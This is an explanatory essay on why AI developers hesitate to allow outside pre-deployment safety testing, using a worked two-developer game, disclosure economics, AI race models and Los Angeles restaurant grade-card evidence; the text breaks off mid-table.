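# Why AI developers hold back from voluntary safety testing: collective action and unequal disclosure

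## What voluntary AI safety testing is and why developers may decline it

AI safety testing checks AI models for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, skill at breaking into computer networks, or a tendency to deceive users. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced models, do much of this testing themselves. Many also let an outside body, called an evaluator, test their models or safety practices. Testing by an evaluator before a model's release is usually called pre-deployment testing.

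Outside testing is mostly voluntary. Developers choose whether and when to give an evaluator access and how much it may see, and their own policies keep that choice open. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of these policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible". Regulators and legislators in the European Union and Illinois have begun to write outside assessment into their rules, but the practice developed without any such requirement.

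*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes uneven participation as of January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators. Google DeepMind used outside testers but did not name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI participated to varying degrees. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside pre-deployment testing of Chinese models.

### What changes hands

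The most limited form of access is through an API, which lets the evaluator send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model produced an output, such as its chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer. White-box access extends to the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers fixed in training; anyone who copies the weights has the model. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and special versions of the model.

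Testers need special versions of a model because the public release refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, asks for a "helpful-only" version that lacks the trained refusals, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task and can bring out hidden ability. Finally, it asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers and for their internal results.

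According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have only black-box access, rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch, and almost never see training data or even basic documentation. AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, have had deeper access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 evaluators also worked inside both companies for short periods.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialise in evaluating AI systems. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is large for the field. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. How independent evaluators are depends partly on definitions. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party (in-house),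 second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent) evaluation. Many evaluators are separate organisations that negotiate their terms with the developer, which puts them between second-party and third-party, although most writing on the subject calls them third parties.

A test can lead to a private fix. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI have both found safety problems that developers repaired before release. A serious enough problem can delay the release, but even a test that finds none takes time. AISI allowed one to two weeks for a light, automated round, including reporting, and several weeks for in-depth work by experts. The evaluator may also publish a report, or the developer may report the results in the system card, the document that describes a model's behaviour and risks.

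A test cannot certify that a system is safe. AISI considers the science too young for an evaluator to give that assurance with confidence. This puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a test can produce specific, quotable bad news, but the best it can show is that certain people looked for certain things and did not find them.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release models of similar quality, and either model will help a user write malicious software with some coaxing. Alder invites an evaluator, who finds the flaw and publishes it. Alder mostly fixes the flaw, but newspapers report that its model helped write malware. Birch invites nobody, so its flaw stays unreported and unfixed. A customer comparing the two sees a record of flaws only for Alder and may well choose Birch, even though Birch's model is now more dangerous.

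This is disclosure asymmetry: the flaws of developers that take part in testing become known, while those of developers that stay out do not. It can give rise to a collective action problem, a situation in which all would be better off if all acted, but each has a reason not to act alone. Alder and Birch might both prefer a world in which evaluators test both models. Customers could then compare like with like, and a disaster that discredits the whole industry would be less likely. But if Alder expects Birch to stay out, Alder does better to stay out too, and Birch can reason in the same way about Alder. (The story assumes that customers do not hold Birch's silence against it. If they do, much of the difficulty disappears.)

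Two other problems are often confused with this one. Free riding on safety knowledge occurs when Alder pays for a test and Birch reads the report, recognises the same flaw in its own model and makes the same repair without paying for a test. Brundage and colleagues count the spread of such lessons among the benefits of outside assessment. The public does benefit, but Alder has paid to help a competitor. Loss of time in a race occurs when Birch releases its model and signs up customers while Alder waits for the evaluator to finish.

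These problems need different remedies. An industry levy, which Brundage and colleagues mention as one way to fund evaluators, would spread the cost of the knowledge. Faster tests, or a waiting period common to all developers, would address the lost time. None of these would help with exposure. Even if the test were free and instantaneous, and Birch learned nothing useful from it, Alder would still be the only one with a published flaw. Keeping the results secret would help with exposure, but then other developers and the public would learn nothing. The discussion below focuses mainly on the exposure of tested developers while untested ones stay hidden, and covers cost and time where they are relevant.

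### Reasons for declining

Developers' reasons for turning evaluators away are partly documented and partly guesswork. One documented reason is concern about trade secrets. In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI favoured opening individual systems to greater scrutiny "provided that security and IP [intellectual property] concerns are addressed". Charnock and colleagues infer that this concern grows when evaluators work on a developer's premises, where they may come across sensitive material by accident. Evaluators take the concern seriously. AISI, for example, restricts information to named groups of staff and uses code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise.

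The evidence that delay deters developers is more ambiguous. The same OpenAI post describes a hypothetical company that knows its in-house testing is inadequate but releases an image-recognition model anyway, because it fears competitors will release one first. This is a developer's account of how developers might behave, not an admission about OpenAI's own conduct. Charnock and colleagues also infer that an assessment takes up staff time and may slow or displace other work.

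Researchers infer that concerns about legal liability and bad publicity may lead developers to decline testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers may fear that evaluators will discover improprieties, and they recommend agreeing in advance on what happens if the law compels disclosure of the findings. Brundage and colleagues observe that public reports of safety incidents can bring a media backlash, which could tempt developers to obscure important information. They also see a legal advantage for the developer, since a record of outside assessment might serve as evidence in court that it took reasonable care. Whether testing helps or hurts the developer overall probably depends on what the evaluator finds, and the developer has to decide whether to allow testing before it knows.

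Requests from several governments at once could also deter developers. Brundage and colleagues list ten members of an international network of government institutes, and note that governments increasingly run their own evaluations. A developer that opens its models to one institute may expect requests from the others. However, the network has organised joint tests, which would reduce the burden.

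Developers may also decline because they doubt the tests. This reason is inferred too, but evaluators themselves describe the tests' weaknesses. Results can depend on the tester's skill, and benchmark questions may have appeared in a model's training data. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators score differently and consider different threats, which makes their results difficult or meaningless to compare. A developer could fairly object that a published flaw reflects the testing method as much as the model.

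None of this shows which reason matters most. A developer that fears bad publicity has an incentive to cite trade secrets instead, because they are a more respectable reason to refuse testing. The researchers who infer developers' reasons also have a stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for evaluators, which would gain from more testing.

### The 2019 account of cooperation

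*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early and careful statement of the idea that safety work poses a collective action problem for AI companies. All three researchers then worked at OpenAI. The paper covers responsible development more broadly than testing, defining it as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, based on evidence most people would accept. This includes being willing to delay or abandon a system.

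Such care takes money and time, and delay matters if the first company to market takes the largest reward. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, each ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a riskier product. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that companies that enter a market late sometimes do better than the pioneers. They present it as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and leave open whether the problem will arise.

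Their definition of a collective action problem is looser than an older one by Jon Elster. Elster required that each party do better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", while they require only that it do better by not cooperating given what it expects others to do. The looser definition covers both the prisoner's dilemma, in which staying out is best whatever the other side does, and the assurance game, in which each side would gladly take part if it could count on the other to do the same. The assurance game is easier to solve, since trust alone may be enough.

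Five factors, in their account, make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: the gains are larger if all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the cooperation of others. OpenAI gives the example of USB connectors, where a maker that departs from the standard mostly succeeds in making its product incompatible.
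- Shared downside: the outcome is worse for everyone if nobody cooperates, as when one accident destroys public trust in a whole industry.

"Exposure", one of Askell and colleagues' five factors, means any loss from cooperating alone. The publication of Alder's flaws would count, but they do not include it. They have in mind a careful company that falls behind in a race. They propose openness as a remedy. Companies should explain their release decisions, admit visitors and open systems to detailed scrutiny, with limits for proprietary code, private data and systems open to misuse. This should raise trust and lower exposure. They do not consider that scrutiny may turn up flaws, that the flaws may become public, and that a rival who stayed closed would then look better by comparison. Where that happens, openness increases exposure.

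Askell and colleagues' account has this gap because it assumes that a company's reputation suffers when it releases an unsafe product. Under disclosure asymmetry, its reputation suffers when people learn that the product is unsafe, and the companies they learn this about may not be the worst ones. The paper's proposal that parties become more open step by step, each in response to the other, does point towards an answer, because neither would have much to gain by defecting at any one stage.

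### Staying on their good side

The voluntary nature of testing affects evaluators most directly through the access they get. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints that the time to study models before release had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. Researchers often shared a single API connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed such constraints to companies granting access by choice. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Axios also blames the pace of development and the price of computing power. Still, a developer required to admit evaluators would find it harder to give them so little time and access.

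Dependence on developers may also affect what evaluators write. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model, which puts implicit pressure on them to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger that access. This is an argument from incentives, not a report of a known case. Outsiders would find it hard to spot a softened conclusion, because the contracts that govern an evaluation's scope and publication are almost always confidential.

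A developer that fears exposure can agree to testing but restrict it. It can give an evaluator access late, limit what the evaluator sees, and negotiate over what may be published, and still state in its system card that outsiders tested the model.

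## A worked model of testing and disclosure

A small game helps to identify the problem between Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers. Its numbers are invented and only illustrative, since nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for real AI companies. The relative sizes of the payoffs matter, as does how far each has to change before a developer makes a different choice.

Each developer is about to release a model. Without knowing the other's choice, it either lets an evaluator test the model and publish the result, or stays out. Four assumptions fix the payoffs:

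- Each model has a serious flaw with probability 1/2, independently of the other.
- Testing is worth 1 to the developer after costs, mostly because it can repair what the evaluator finds.
- A published flaw moves business worth 6 to a rival that has no published flaw.
- A clean result moves business worth 2 from a rival that has not tested. This amount, K, stands for how much buyers distrust a developer that stays out.

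If neither developer tests, both get 0. If both test, business moves only when one model proves flawed and the other clean. Alder is as likely to gain business as to lose it, so the expected transfer is zero and each developer expects a payoff of 1, the value of testing itself. If Alder tests alone, it loses 6 half the time and gains 2 the other half, so it expects 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, while Birch expects 3 − 1 = 2. In the table, Alder's payoff comes first.

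| | Birch tests | Birch stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alder stays out** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alder gains 1 by staying out, whatever Birch does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if Birch tests, and 0 instead of −1 if Birch does not. Birch is in the same position, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers stay out, leave their flaws unrepaired and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had tested.

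The cost of the test does not explain why Alder holds back, because testing recovers that cost and Alder would test if it had no competitors.

The game is crude. It assumes that customers only switch between the two developers, so a flaw never drives them away from both. It also assumes that accidents don't harm outsiders and that the developers play only once. K is fixed, although in practice it would depend on what buyers infer from a developer's silence.

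### Changing the payoffs

Suppose buyers grow more suspicious of developers that stay out, so that K rises. Testing alone is worth K/2 − 2, and staying out while the rival tests is worth 3 − K/2. Once K exceeds 4, testing beats staying out in both columns of the table. At K = 5, a developer whose rival stays out gets 0.5 by testing and 0 by staying out, and one whose rival tests gets 1 by testing and 0.5 by staying out. Buyers' suspicion is then enough to make both developers test without compulsion. Only evidence about actual buyers can show whether they are that suspicious.

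Suppose instead that when both developers test, customers and governments trust the industry more, and each developer gains a further 2. Joint testing then pays 3 each, and the other payoffs stay as they were. Alder now prefers to test if Birch tests (3 against 2) and to stay out if Birch stays out (0 against −1), which makes this an assurance game. If Alder puts the chance of Birch testing at p, testing is worth 3p − (1 − p) and staying out is worth 2p. The two are equal at p = 1/2. A believable announcement by Birch that it will test could therefore persuade Alder to test, by raising p above 1/2. In the original game, Alder would stay out even if it believed the announcement.

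In the table, staying out leaves a developer 1 better off than testing, so a penalty for staying out makes testing the better choice once the penalty's expected value exceeds 1. If a regulator manages to impose penalties one time in ten, a fine of 20 would be enough, but a fine of 5 would not, because its expected value is 0.5.

Confidentiality removes the transfers. If the evaluator reports only to the developer, testing is worth 1 whatever the rival does, so both developers test and repair what they can, but the public learns nothing.

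Selective disclosure, in which Alder publishes a clean result but withholds a bad one, looks even better for it. Testing alone is then worth 1 + 1 = 2, because Alder collects K when the result is clean and loses nothing when it is bad. But this works only while buyers assume that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested.

Alder may also have learned something about its own model from in-house tests. If it puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1/4, it expects 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1 from testing alone, which is better than 0. If Birch tests as well, Alder expects 2.5 from testing and 2 from staying out. A confident developer will therefore test regardless of what its rival does, and buyers who understand this should think worse of developers that stay silent.

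### The unraveling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that if sellers can prove their quality at negligible cost, all but the worst will do so. The best sellers disclose to get a better price, then the next best, and so on down, because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. Hotz and Xiao (2006) point out in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that a law requiring disclosure would then be redundant.

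*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, goes through the argument step by step. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, sellers are spread evenly along that scale, and buyers pay for the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, everything sells for 50, so sellers above 50 gain by disclosing. Once they do, the remaining undisclosed products average 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then have a reason to disclose too, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until only the worst seller hasn't disclosed, and buyers can infer its quality from that.

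Applied to AI, the argument implies that K will rise without intervention. A few confident developers invite evaluators, customers notice which developers have not, and the reluctant ones follow. But Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers know their quality exactly and can prove it for free, and that buyers know this and draw the right conclusion. Hotz and Xiao also note that industries have fought compulsory disclosure. Lobbying by American car dealers in 1976 led to the end of compulsory inspection and disclosure for used cars. Restaurants fought hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles in 1998, and hospitals fought compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. Trade associations would have little reason to spend money opposing disclosure if silence helped only the worst seller.

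### How silence survives

Disclosure may cost something, as the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983. Keep the even spread of quality from 0 to 100 and suppose disclosing costs 10. A seller of quality 20 who discloses is left with 10. If everyone below 20 stays silent, undisclosed products also average 10, so the process stops there and the bottom fifth never discloses. For an AI developer, the 10 could represent a leaked trade secret or the weeks that a credible outside test takes.

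Buyers may also be unsure whether the seller knows anything. Ronald Dye based a 1985 model on this possibility, and Golding had worked out a version three years earlier. In Dye's model, each firm tests its product, but the test is inconclusive with probability p. A firm with a bad result can claim to have none, and buyers cannot tell whether it is telling the truth. Firms then hide every result below a cut-off. If quality is spread evenly and buyers are indifferent to risk, the cut-off lies a fraction √p / (1 + √p) of the way up the quality scale. If one test in four is inconclusive, firms hide results in the bottom third of the scale, and half of the silent firms are hiding a result while the other half have none. Even if only one test in a hundred is inconclusive, firms can hide results in about the bottom eleventh.

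This exception fits AI well, because when Birch publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it found a flaw, looked and found nothing conclusive, or never looked. Golding considered whether a firm could earn a reputation for publishing everything and so charge more for its untested products. He was doubtful, because a firm with a good record would be tempted to pass off a few products it knew were bad as untested.

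Hotz and Xiao showed that firms may withhold information about quality even when disclosure is free and buyers know that the seller is informed. In their model, two firms sit at opposite ends of a line, and the buyers spread between them prefer the nearer firm, other things being equal. Each firm's quality is equally likely to be high or low. Some buyers want only adequate quality, while others value every improvement. A firm that proves its quality is high can make the two products closer substitutes, so that buyers switch more readily and both firms have to cut prices. A firm that reveals low quality loses some buyers altogether. With certain mixes of buyers, a firm therefore does best to disclose nothing, whether its product is good or bad. Two developers whose models both earned a clean report might be in this position, because they would have little left to compete on but price.

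### When sellers have to decide whether to look

So far the sellers either know their quality or have tried to find out. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) asked whether a seller would test at all. Their result, which they called paradoxical, is that a seller will test and disclose unless the law makes disclosure mandatory.

In this example, an AI model is worth 100 to buyers if it is sound and 40 if it is flawed. Both cases are equally likely, so an untested model is worth 70 on average. Testing costs nothing, and the seller can prove the result, but buyers cannot see whether the seller has tested.

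When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't keep paying 70 to silent sellers. If they did, every seller would test, because it could get 100 by disclosing good news and still get 70 by keeping quiet about bad news, an average of 85. Only sellers with bad news would then stay silent, so buyers would offer silent sellers only 40. A seller that had never tested would get 40 too, since it can't prove its ignorance and buyers know that testing is free. Every seller therefore tests, and discloses if the news is good.

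Now suppose that a rule meant to inform buyers requires sellers to disclose every result they have, and that sellers obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller has not tested, rather than that it is hiding a bad result, so they offer it 70. Testing would bring 100 or 40, which also averages 70. The seller therefore gains nothing on average by testing, and even a trivial cost or a slight dislike of risk will deter it. Alder has even less reason to test, because it would lose on average. It would lose 6 if it published a flaw and gain only 2 from a clean result.

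Matthews and Postlewaite also questioned whether buyers gain from being informed. They considered firms that can learn their products' quality only after deciding what to produce, and ignored how price changes affect buyers' overall wealth. Buyers and firms both prefer that buyers stay uninformed if an extra dollar is worth more to someone who owns a better product, and that buyers be informed if it is worth less. This part of the analysis concerns ordinary differences in quality and has little bearing on flaws that endanger third parties.

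The paradox depends heavily on testing being free, because a seller that would have to pay for a test can plausibly say it did not run one. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a market in which an intermediary charges a high fee for a test and either of two outcomes can sustain itself. In one, sellers test. In the other, no seller tests, because buyers treat silence as "no news" and pay the average price. With the figures above, both outcomes are possible for any fee between 15 and 30. If buyers expect testing, a seller that stays silent gets 40 and one that tests gets 70 less the fee, so sellers test. If buyers do not expect testing, a seller that stays silent gets 70 and one that tests gets 85 less the fee, so sellers stay silent. A market with little outside testing may therefore stay that way because customers do not expect it.

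### Too much testing or too little

Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive because sellers can hide bad results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that this gives sellers a socially excessive incentive to gather information. If a silent seller gets 70, the seller would pay up to 15 for a test even if it only told buyers something they would soon discover anyway. He therefore favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers, though buyers who investigate before making an offer may need to be free to stay silent. Shavell distinguished information that only arrives early from information that makes the thing sold more valuable. A test that leads a developer to repair a dangerous flaw provides the second kind, so excessive testing is less of a concern here.

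His case for mandatory disclosure also depends on seller and buyer being equally ignorant at the start. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, if the seller already knows more before it investigates, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and, under certain conditions, voluntary disclosure does better. AI developers resemble such sellers because they usually test in-house before an evaluator arrives.

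Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model the trade-off for dangerous products. Each firm can learn how much harm its product will do, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Buyers know the range of possible harm but cannot tell whether a silent firm has investigated. A firm gains more from investigating under voluntary disclosure because it can hide a bad result, and because a firm with no result fares worse when buyers suspect it of hiding one. Firms therefore investigate more, and the public hears more good news and less bad. Under mandatory disclosure, firms must share everything they learn, but they investigate less. With a linear demand curve, a firm captures only half of what the information is worth to society, so it investigates too little.

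Either disclosure rule can be better, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which. The liability rule can matter more than the choice between them. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation need not care about the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If buyers can take precautions, a strictly liable firm has a reason to publish even bad results, because customers who are warned will suffer less harm and the firm will pay less compensation. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless, and the original comparison between the disclosure rules still applies.

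Two of Polinsky and Shavell's assumptions limit how well their result applies to Alder and Birch. They gave each firm a different product so that one firm's disclosure would not affect the others, which leaves out the gain to a rival that stays silent. Their model therefore probably understates how much mandatory disclosure discourages testing in a market like AI. They also treated harm as fixed, so a firm that discovers a danger can only reflect it in the price or hide it. The chance to repair a flaw would give developers a further reason to test.

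### Catching firms that hide results

A disclosure rule also needs someone to enforce it. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) modeled a firm whose product either works or has harmful side effects. The firm can pay for a trial, which may be positive, negative or inconclusive. It cannot forge a positive result but can hide a negative one, though an agency may catch and fine the firm. They had drug trials in mind, including the case of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004. Investigators later found that Merck had failed to warn of the drug's dangers before withdrawing it.

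Enforcement affects buyers' beliefs as well as the firm's expected fine. Buyers are wary of a firm that shows them no positive result, which Dahm and colleagues call the scepticism effect. When the agency inspects the firm and finds nothing, buyers become less wary, especially if the agency is good at detecting concealment. This confidence effect helps a firm with no evidence at all, so a firm that would have reported honestly gains less from running the trial. A firm that planned to hide bad results also has less reason to run it, because stricter enforcement raises its expected fine. Under stricter enforcement, firms therefore report more honestly but run fewer trials.

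The best fine may therefore be smaller than the largest one available. Better inspection may also require a higher fine, because it makes an uncaught firm look more trustworthy and so raises the reward for hiding. For most offences, by contrast, a government that catches more offenders can lower the fine and deter just as well. Dahm and colleagues nevertheless found that enforcement was often beneficial in the examples they explored. Their argument for leniency comes from an example in which a single policy covers several markets, and making it strict stops testing altogether in one of them.

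They also cite their earlier finding that a public register of the trials a firm has begun does not prevent selective reporting. A voluntary database of results does prevent it if firms without results can use the database to prove they have none, because a firm hiding its results can then no longer pass for one of them. An AI developer that claims not to have tested has no comparable way to prove it.

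Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gives a reason to tolerate some secrecy. A company runs free tests until a deadline, when a regulator with a higher safety standard decides whether to keep the product on the market or withdraw it. If the regulator is inclined to keep the product and can watch the tests, a company with a much lower standard may stop early, because more testing could produce weak evidence of a flaw that is just enough to get the product withdrawn. If the company can test in private, it continues and reports any flaw that is serious even by its own standard, which leaves both sides better off. When the two standards are close, the company would test just as much in public, so secrecy only lets it withhold findings that the regulator should see. Confidential testing of AI models therefore makes most sense where developers and governments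 disagree sharply about acceptable risk, provided that developers will act on the worst findings.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to test

Much of the confusion about compulsory rules comes from conflating a duty to test, which requires a developer to obtain results, with a duty to disclose, which requires it to publish whatever results it has. If Alder and Birch comply fully and the original numbers apply, the two duties combine as follows.

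| | No duty to disclose | Duty to disclose every result |
|---|---|---|
| **No duty to test** | Both test; buyers see clean results only | Neither tests; buyers see nothing |
| **Duty to test** | Both test; buyers see clean results and can infer the flaws | Both test; buyers see everything |

The duty to disclose does harm on its own because it exposes only those who test. The duty to test affects disclosure even without a rule about publication. If buyers know that Birch must have a result, Birch can no longer plead ignorance, and its silence suggests a flaw. This restores one of the missing conditions for the unraveling argument, but the effect still depends on buyers knowing the law and on publication being cheap.

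Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also require them to disclose everything. But regulators have to specify the tests, and they know less than the firms do. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they don't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how durable the cables are. An AI rule that named particular hazards would leave similar gaps. This problem is relevant to the testing duties that European and American legislators have drafted.

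If developers choose the test themselves, the gaps are likely to be larger. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) analysed sellers that do not initially know their own quality and can pay for a test they choose. Simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and a public authority could improve outcomes by raising the pass standard. Golding adds that compulsory testing gives firms a reason to improve their products, because they can no longer sell poor products without their quality being known. Whether the improvement is worth the cost of testing everyone depends on the product.

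### What models of AI races add

Most formal models of AI races leave out customers and describe how fast and how carefully developers build when one of them may win a large prize and an accident may destroy it. They rarely include the publication of flaws, but they are useful here for their implications about promises, common rules and what rivals can see of each other.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race in which each team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, but a team that ignores them may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Suppose ignoring precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. If the probability of disaster is below 1/3, ignoring precautions is better for both the team and the group. If it is above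 7/9, teams follow precautions on their own. Between those values, the group would do better if teams followed precautions, but teams that copy whatever succeeds tend to end up ignoring them.

Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both teams make it. Teams that break it lose speed as a punishment, while those that never promise go unpunished. This produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking where it did little harm. The scheme works only if a team can tell when its partner has cut corners, and AI developers would have to learn this from something like outside testing.

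In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Adding firms increases both speed and danger. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researchers say that a firm which credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. The testing game lacks this effect because Birch's decision to test gives Alder no reason to follow, unless joint testing brings some extra reward. The researchers also suggest that firms may support regulation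 because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep up.

One developer's restraint matters less in the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Each developer captures the gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger. In an illustrative calibration, three racing developers get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on the share of resources going into research would extend that to 69 months. Gan also considers an idealised case in which every developer immediately publishes its capability findings. This is a kind of reciprocal disclosure, though of discoveries rather than flaws. Because no developer can then get ahead, the race slows to the coordinated pace.

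There is less laboratory evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option, and a rival's unsafe behaviour also influenced players' choices. The races were short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the analysis was exploratory rather than preregistered. Still, the findings suggest that developers trailing their rivals may be the hardest to persuade to test voluntarily.

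Rivals can also deter each other from cheating over time if they can see what the others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats a developer's internal capabilities as visible to others only after a lag. Racing by everyone is always a stable outcome, but the threat to resume racing once someone cheats can also sustain a slower pace. A longer lag makes cooperation harder to sustain, as the testing game shows. Suppose Alder and Birch play it repeatedly, and each stops testing for good once it discovers that the other has not tested. A cheater gets 2 a round instead of 1 until it is discovered, and 0 afterwards. If discovery takes one round, neither developer gains by cheating as long as each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If discovery takes two rounds, each must value the next round at least about 71% as much.

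*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a frightening incident would not by itself change how players behave in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. They may come to believe that disaster is more likely, but coming second is still worth almost nothing, so they keep racing unless the incident leads governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability.

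In that model, everyone sees the incident. In practice, a developer may get the first warning from its own tests, and its rivals must decide whether to believe it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, describes this case using two competing developers, each with a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both may set too high a threshold of risk for acting because they fear falling behind, and then even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap.

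Selective disclosure makes things worse. In the product models, sellers of cars and drugs hide bad news to protect their sales, but a developer in a race may have a reason to exaggerate bad news, because a rival that believes the warning will slow down. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears, so a developer that shares only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in warnings that are true. A warning is most credible to rivals that are already close to verifying the evidence themselves. An evaluator with access to both developers' models could bring them closer to that point, as long as each trusts the evaluator more than it trusts its competitor.

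## How buyers respond to silence and to published flaws

In the worked model, Alder and Birch both test voluntarily if buyers distrust a silent developer enough (K exceeds 4). Economists have found that the buyers they observed, both in the laboratory and in ordinary markets, were mostly too trusting of silent sellers.

### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests the unraveling argument with a simple game. A sender has private information and chooses whether to pass it on to a receiver, who then has to act with or without it.

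Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many believed that the withheld information was more favourable than it was, so their mistakes were not simply due to carelessness.

If buyers trust silent sellers even a little too much, many low-quality sellers can gain by staying silent. In the earlier example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose buyers pay a silent seller a price midway between 50, the average for all sellers, and the true average for silent ones. Every seller below about 33 then stays silent. Their products are worth about 17 on average, but buyers pay about 33 for them.

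Jin and colleagues found this excess trust among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Someone who repeatedly learns what the sender withheld has a chance to correct the mistake, so how well the finding applies to real buyers depends a good deal on how often they find out. A simple game also leaves out resources that business customers have, such as professional advisers and the chance to ask the seller directly.

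### Los Angeles puts grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county voted for hygiene grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors already visited every restaurant about twice a year, at random times, but restaurants did not have to display the results. Under the new rule, inspectors issued a card after each visit: A for a score of 90 or more, B for the 80s, C for the 70s, and the score itself for anything lower.

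Restaurants throughout the county had the same compulsory inspection and received the same type of card, but each of the 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to require posting. In cities that had not adopted the posting rule, the owner chose whether to display the card. By the end of 1998, about 80% of the restaurants studied were in places with compulsory posting.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this difference to compare the two rules. They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection scores and quarterly revenue from confidential sales tax records. They found no sign that cities with unusually clean or dirty restaurants had adopted the rule first, which would have made the comparison misleading, and attributed the delays in adoption to bureaucracy.

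After allowing for two changes in how inspectors calculated scores, Jin and Leslie estimated that scores rose by 4.4 points where posting was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. The small gap could mean that a credible, standard card is enough to make restaurants compete on hygiene, much as the unraveling argument predicts. It could also mean that restaurants were preparing for compulsory posting, which most cities that started with the voluntary rule adopted within a year. Jin and Leslie therefore did not treat the result as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

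Revenue is better evidence of what customers believed. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. Jin and Leslie estimated the following changes after inspectors issued cards.

| Grade | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| B | +0.7% | Not reliably different from A |
| C | −1% | Not reliably different from A |

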